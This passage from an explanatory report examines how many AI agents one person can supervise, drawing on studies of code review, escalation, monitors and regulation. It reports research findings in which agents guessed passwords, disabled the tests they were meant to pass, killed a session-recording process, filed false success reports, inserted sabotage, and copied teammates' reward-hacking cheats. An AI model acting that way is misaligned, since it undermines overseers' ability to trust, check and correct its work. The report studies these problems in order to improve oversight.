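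The trial probably underestimates some of the tool's benefits. Fourteen people finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot, so they could not have completed more by working faster. Six of the eight who used it first said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, which would have narrowed the difference. But participants watched a five-minute training video before using ParallelPilot and got no equivalent training for the ordinary tools, and they worked for the company that had developed ParallelPilot. The researchers tested the planning, recording and monitoring features together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

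Twenty minutes is also too short to show what happens when someone returns to an agent after lunch. The biggest limitation for estimating how many agents one person can supervise is that participants did not have to review code or merge changes. The trial shows that a dashboard can help one person keep about three agents working, but not that the same person could also check everything the agents produce.

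### Review falls behind

AI has greatly increased the amount of code that companies produce. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and that human developers review the AI-written code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If people produced eight times as much code but spent the same number of hours reviewing it, each line would get an eighth of the review time.

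The most detailed evidence of what happens to review comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. On their more cautious estimate, the researchers attribute an increase of about 46% to each developer's own use of AI and the rest to changes across the company.

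The company also had more developers opening pull requests, so the total rose 3.1-fold. The table starts with 100 pull requests and applies the reported percentages.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one colleague | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a colleague | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any colleague | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |

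People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers would probably have commented on more if they had examined the additional code as closely as before, though some of the approvals without comment may have followed careful reading.

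The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same place. This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but He and colleagues point out that their measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain.

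The study didn't record how many agents each developer ran at once, so it can't show how review changes with each additional agent. It counts only reviews by people other than the author, so it leaves out any checks, however thorough, that developers made of an agent's code before opening the pull request. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI tools, with no limits on their use.

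Public software projects show a similar gap between writing and review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research and development projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For people who ran fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%, but it had been only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before such agents were in use. About 30 of the 50 percentage points between the groups therefore predated the agents, perhaps because these people worked on projects with fewer reviewers.

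*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. Projects approved AI-assisted pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The opposite was true of code written without AI, which makes more sense because occasional contributors usually know the code less well.

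### Letting agents do the reviewing

Developers have responded by handing review to agents. Park and colleagues found that developers delegated review more than any other supervisory activity. Some looked at the code only after agents had reviewed it several times, because people and agents catch different kinds of errors. Others kept some supervision for themselves so that they would still understand the work.

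*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own, and 14% used agents that assigned review work to other agents. The interviews suggest that people turn to AI because they have more to review, but the survey doesn't support the idea that AI review solves that problem. AI comments also create some work, since 89% of the developers checked whether the comments were valid.

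Human review is not a dependable safeguard either. Long and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with a coding agent that inserted sabotage into the code, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common failing was barely reviewing the code. A company that requires human approval for every change may therefore gain little if the reviewer has no time to read it.

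### Reading speed and agent output

Long and colleagues cite several comparisons between how fast agents write and how fast people read. The best documented uses tokens, the pieces of text that an AI model produces. TraceLab, a 2026 study of how coding agents use computing power, measured 34 to 47 tokens per second. A 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, which is 5.3 tokens per second at about 0.75 words per token. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as a person reads. Three agents writing constantly at 40 tokens per second would together write about 23 times as fast as a person reads.

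This comparison is rough. Agents often wait for tests, which lowers their average output. But 238 words a minute is a speed for reading prose, and people usually check unfamiliar code more slowly.

Long and colleagues also cite figures for code alone, from a 2026 blog post by Blake Crosley. Agents write 140 to 200 meaningful lines a minute, according to the post, and a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40. Crosley gives a ratio of five to seven, but the same ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 10. These numbers have a weaker basis than Brysbaert's, which combine the results of many reading experiments.

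A developer doesn't have to read everything an agent writes. Long and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study in which one user task led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output. Reading it all would take 13 minutes, or 40 minutes for three such tasks. The finished code can be much shorter. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request in April 2026 changed 61 lines, which would take one and a half to three minutes to read at Crosley's speeds.

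People can therefore keep up with several agents if they skip most of the intermediate output and read only the result. But they may not learn why the agent chose one approach over another, or what it tried first. They then have to work out from the code alone whether the approach was sound, which can take far longer than reading 61 lines.

### Work other than programming

There is much less evidence about people who run several agents for other kinds of work. In Anthropic's February 2026 data on agents its customers had built, software engineering accounted for nearly half of actions. Customer service, sales, finance and other fields each made up no more than a few per cent.

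Long and colleagues cite a six-week trial in which people oversaw three research agents at once. The users had more information than they could manage, so the researchers sorted the agents' records into categories. In trials of another tool, DoubleAgents, agents helped people organise events, and support for monitoring the agents reduced the time spent on review. These trials suggest that the difficulty isn't limited to coding, but they don't establish how many agents one person can handle.

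Programming may also be an unusually easy case. A developer can run automated tests, compare two versions of a file line by line, and undo a change that turns out badly. Someone whose agents write to customers cannot undo a message that a customer has already read. They might have to check each message before it goes out, and could then supervise fewer agents.

### Agents started and agents supervised

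Claims that one person runs dozens or hundreds of agents can be true without showing how many that person supervises. A lead agent can divide a large job into parts and start another agent, called a subagent, for each part. The developer gives instructions to the lead agent, which passes them on to the subagents, collects their results and reports back.

Suppose a developer starts five lead agents, and each of them starts 20 subagents. By the end of the day, the agents have produced 30 pull requests. The developer reads ten carefully and approves the rest after a glance or an automated review.

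| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents started | 105 |
| Agents whose questions reach the developer | 5 |
| Pull requests produced | 30 |
| Pull requests the developer reads carefully | 10 |

The developer is responsible for all 105 agents, so the formal supervisory span is 105 if they all run at once. But the developer deals directly with only five of them, and with a third of what those five produce. Increasing the number of subagents per lead agent from 20 to 40 would nearly double the formal span without giving the developer any more questions to answer.

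Large claims usually use the first figure, the number of agents started, because it is the easiest to obtain. Software records every agent that starts, but nobody routinely records how much of the output a person has read. The number of agents also sounds more impressive than the number of pull requests, much as a robotaxi company's ratio looks better when it includes parked cars. Since automatic approval has replaced most permission requests, a subagent can start and finish without a person interacting with it.

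Handing supervision to a lead agent can also introduce new errors. A subagent treats the lead agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so a task the user never requested can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the lead agent hands it over, and checks the subagent's actions again before the results go back. If the second check finds a problem, it adds a warning for the lead agent but doesn't discard the results. The user may never see that warning.

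One simple way to test such claims is to calculate the time available for review. If 200 agents each deliver one result a day, a person who spends eight hours only on review has 2.4 minutes for each result. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the person can check 48 results, and the other 152 get only automated checks or none.

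## Which lessons from fleets apply to AI agents

Companies can assign many trucks or robotaxis to one person partly because of how those machines behave. The table lists the lessons from fleets and the condition each one depends on.

| Lesson from fleets | Condition |
|---|---|
| People can answer requests instead of watching every unit | A unit knows when it needs help |
| Problems can wait in a queue | A unit has a safe way to stop |
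| A company can staff for average demand | Units fail independently of one another |
| Better machines let each person cover more of them | The work is quick to check |

The last condition seldom matters for vehicles, because nobody has to inspect a trip once the robotaxi has dropped off its passenger. An agent, however, leaves behind code, a report or a set of bookings that someone may have to check.

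### Whether agents ask for help

A request desk works for robotaxis because a car can usually detect that it is stuck. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can do the same. It gave eight AI models repair tasks and then broke something the agent needed. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in a folder it had no permission to change. In almost every run where only outside help could get the work moving again, the agent had seen enough to know this, after 7.5 steps on average. Agents then made about 39 more tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, and 34% of runs used all 80 steps allowed. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass, always after they had seen enough to stop.

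Agents stopped much sooner when the researchers gave them a tool for handing the task to a person and told them when to use it. The share of runs that used up all their steps fell to 6.7%. But the smaller of two Qwen models handed over only 20% of the tasks it could not finish. In ten runs, the tool also led agents to give up on faults that would have cleared if they had kept trying. The eight models were not the strongest available by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

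The person who takes over also needs to know what the agent has already done. An AI judge rated 74% of the handover notes as sufficient to act on. Nearly all the others described the fault well but left out some of the agent's progress, such as what it had changed or tested. The person would have to work that out from the code, which would make each interaction longer.

A locked folder produces an error message, but an ambiguous or incomplete instruction may not, so agents find it harder to detect. In Scale AI's benchmark, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), some models confidently made wrong assumptions about what was missing, while others detected a problem but asked questions too broad to resolve it. Training improved one model's judgement about when to ask, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task. Developers can therefore work on this condition, although most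 agents do not yet meet it reliably.

### Failures that look like success

When a robotaxi stalls in a junction, other drivers and the police can see it, even if the car never asks for help. An AI agent that fails may report that it has finished. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports that agents had given developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. A report can misdescribe work that is otherwise sound, so this figure is not the share of tasks that failed.

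In one case, an agent reported that it had repaired a database that was missing some tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had added code to create the tables, but the code discarded every instruction for creating them because each one began with a comment.

Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of agent time, not counting the time the user spent reading and typing. A developer who received ten reports a day and caught a false claim in nearly four of them would send about 16 extra messages. Missing the claims would save that time, but the developer would then be building on unfinished work.

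*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that AI agents in simulated customer service claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 47% of the retail tasks, but only 3% of the telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed. Advani suggests that this independent check may explain the difference, although the telecom tasks could also differ in other ways.

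In the drone experiments, problems that the operator hadn't noticed caused far longer waits than queueing did. The operator would eventually see that a drone had stopped, but an agent's false report can go unnoticed for months. An agent's supervisor therefore can't rely only on requests for help and has to check some of the work that seems fine.

### When better agents need more review

Suppose an agent runs for 60 minutes and its result takes 10 minutes to review. The fan-out formula gives 60 ÷ 10 + 1, or seven agents per person. If a better agent does four times as much work in the same hour and review time grows to 40 minutes, the fan-out falls to 60 ÷ 40 + 1, or 2.5.

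The person finishes no more work with the better agents, because each piece still takes ten minutes to check, which limits one person to six an hour. The table compares this improvement with other possible changes to an agent or its review.

| Agent and review | Fan-out | Pieces finished per hour | Pieces checked per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Four times the work in one hour | 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
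| Four times the work in four hours | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Four times the work in one hour, each piece half as long to check | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Four times the work in one hour, one piece in four checked | 7 | 24 | 6 |

Increasing the time an agent can work alone (its neglect time) from one hour to four leaves the fan-out at seven, because the person also has four times as much work to review. A longer neglect time lets one person supervise more trucks because driving doesn't leave a backlog to review, but it lets them supervise more agents only if they can check the work faster or less often.

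Automatic tests make checking easier. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes trials in which software agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes in their own reasoning. They still solved 72% of their tasks because failed tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. Agents that operated ordinary computer programs usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, because those programs gave them less feedback on whether a fix had worked.

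Supervisors can check less often if agents become reliable enough. In the last row of the table, 18 pieces an hour go out unchecked, or 144 in an eight-hour day. If one piece in 100 has a serious fault, one or two of those 144 will be seriously faulty. For only one such piece to go out unchecked in a month of 20 working days, the fault rate would have to fall to about one in 2,900. A supervisor can do better by checking the riskiest pieces instead of a random quarter, but someone or something then has to judge which ones are risky.

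### Faults that agents share

When a blackout stops hundreds of robotaxis, the staff who answer their requests for help at least know that something is wrong. If 50 copies of an AI model misread an instruction in the same way, they may send no requests, and the supervisor receives 50 results that look finished.

Programs written by different agents tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote software to the same specification, this time with agents writing the software. They ran 48 of the programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

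Having three programs vote on each answer still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model had written all the programs, that share was below 30%. A company that wants a second opinion should therefore get it from a different model.

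One advantage of shared faults is that a supervisor who finds the misreading in one result knows to look for it in the other 49. The supervisor would have to find 50 unrelated mistakes one by one.

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that a correct program could not pass. It could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the test, or it could cheat by breaking its instructions and writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

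Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each teammate had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated, apparently because the team instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. Once the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

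If a developer runs seven of these agents separately, and one in 14 cheats on average, there is a 40% chance that at least one will cheat. If the agents share a record and the automatic check accepts one agent's cheating, nearly all the agents that see it may copy it. The developer could not predict this from the average rate for agents working alone.

Cheating spread among agents even when a reviewer rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. One explanation is that they learned a working method from the record, even if it was labelled as rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record helps.

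Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of other agents that cheated reached only 12%. Warnings worked much less well when the cheat was labelled "accepted" in the record. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the cheat had that label, compared with 20% when it had no label.

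How far this applies to ordinary work is uncertain. Every problem had a faulty test, so honest agents could not pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Still, the results are a good reason not to show agents one another's work as "accepted" until it has passed a check they cannot see.

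### Tasks that can pause and actions that cannot be undone

AI agents can usually wait longer for help than vehicles can. If 30 agents ask for help at once and each answer takes two minutes, the last one waits almost an hour. That delay would cause a crisis like the one in San Francisco for robotaxis in traffic, but it might do little harm if the agents are working for a developer who is at lunch. A surge of requests is therefore less dangerous with agents, and one person can supervise many of them even if the answers come slowly.

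A pause is safe only if the agent has not left something half done. An agent that has booked the flights for a trip but not the hotel can't wait indefinitely. A pause also doesn't repair damage the agent has already caused. An audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found 65 unsafe actions, all unnecessary for the task and 75% irreversible. In one run, the agent killed the process that was recording its session, yet the benchmark still counted the task as solved.

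The safest time to stop is therefore just before such an action. But asking a person first has a cost too, and it helps only if the person would notice a mistake. An agent should ask first when:

chance the action is wrong × chance the person notices × damage nobody can undo > cost of the interruption and the wait

The table applies this to four actions, using invented figures. Each interruption takes two minutes of someone's time, which costs $2 at $60 an hour, and the person notices half of the mistakes.

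| Action | Chance it is wrong | Lasting damage if wrong | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file that has a saved earlier version | 1 in 20 | $1 | $0.03 |
| Email one customer | 1 in 50 | $50 | $0.50 |
| Email 10,000 customers | 1 in 50 | $20,000 | $200 |
| Delete a database that has no backup | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $500 |

Editing the file is the action most likely to be wrong, but it doesn't need approval because the agent or the user can restore the old version. Deleting the database needs approval even though it is rarely a mistake. Even if the person notices only one mistake in 20, asking is still worth $20 for the mass email and $50 for the database. After dozens of permission requests, Anthropic's testers caught only about one in 20 dangerous commands, which is also a reason to keep the list of actions that need approval short.

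If the rule is applied only to one action at a time, an agent could send 10,000 separate emails without needing approval for any of them. So there should also be limits on totals, such as money spent or messages sent in an hour. Actions that weaken later checks need approval as well, even if they do no immediate damage. These include turning off a log, changing a test, or giving the agent access to more systems.

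Sometimes a company can make an action reversible instead of asking a person to approve it. It can hold outgoing emails for an hour, or move deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. This takes much less attention, but it works only if someone discovers the mistake in time.

### Who should do the checking

Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that a supervisor with hundreds of agents can't command them all and has to decide which ones deserve attention. Escalation rules would determine when an agent pauses to wait for a person.

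*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) works out what such rules could look like when several agents share one person. An agent can look for missing information itself, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Unlike a stopped car, an agent can keep working while it waits, so it can benefit from asking early if it has other work to do. Which question the person should answer first depends on everything else in the queue. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for how each pair of tasks delayed each other reduced the total burden, including delay, searching and interruptions, by 18% to 31% on average compared with common rules.

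These rules manage the questions that reach the queue, but an agent that doesn't detect its own failure won't ask one. The model also assumes that searches and answers are always correct. A company may also raise the threshold for asking when it is short of staff. Wang and colleagues note that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' thresholds in this way. A higher threshold keeps the queue short, but agents then make more decisions alone when people have the least time to check them.

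Another proposal is to have AI monitors check the work first and send people only what looks wrong. Monitors don't get tired, and the better ones now find many problems. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of what it did. With GPT-6 Astra, the detector scored 93% on a measure that balances how well it identifies faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers just asked it to find unfaithful claims.

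Monitors can be wrong in the same way as the agents they check. The older AI judges that Advani tested scored at most 0.65 on customer-service tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was partly because they took an agent's confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple program that used word frequencies scored 0.83. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both answered a question wrongly in one dataset, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. It also reports that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

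Adding a second monitor may help less than expected if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Two monitors that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but 5% if the second missed half of the faults that the first missed. A monitor that checks the result, such as whether a refund is in the database, is more useful than one that only reads the agent's account of it.

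A cap on agents per person, like China's rule of one remote safety officer for every three taxis, would be easier to enforce. It would also keep someone from starting 200 agents and claiming to supervise them all. But a cap of seven would be too high for the agents whose work takes 40 minutes to review and unnecessarily low for agents whose work takes one minute. Companies could also get around it by replacing several small agents with one that does more.

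Limiting unreviewed work would make more sense. The software could block new tasks while, say, ten results are waiting for review. The pace of new tasks would then adjust to how long reviews take, although people could still clear the queue by approving results without reading them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the people legally responsible for AI agents cannot keep up with them, because agents act too fast and too often. It proposes that these people set rules in advance, as an investor sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares. Software outside the agent would then check each action against the rules before it happened. The rules could also limit how many further agents an agent may create. Foster argues similarly, on technical grounds, that it may be impossible to prove that an agent will never decide to do something dangerous, but that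 a small, trusted program can prevent it from carrying out that decision.

Built-in limits work well for harms that people can define precisely, such as spending over $1,000 or deleting a customer's records. They work less well when the harm depends on meaning. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could stay within a price ceiling, deal only with approved companies, and still mislead customers. Their design therefore has an AI model judge some actions and sends unresolved cases to a person, which reduces human oversight without removing it. They haven't yet measured how much the design would reduce unlawful acts. Built-in limits can replace many approvals, but someone still has to check whether the permitted work is good.

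### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit assessment, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, spot problems, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

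The EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it, but sets no maximum number of systems per person. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and asylum. Because this rule sets a minimum number of people per match, the workload grows with the number of matches.

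For other high-risk systems, the provider can specify oversight measures for the customer to carry out. These could presumably include a limit on how many agents one person supervises or how many results may wait for review. The requirements will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, after a 16-month delay (National Law Review), and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope). Until regulators or courts interpret "effectively", a company with one person supervising 200 high-risk agents will have to judge for itself whether that person can notice a problem in time to use the stop button.
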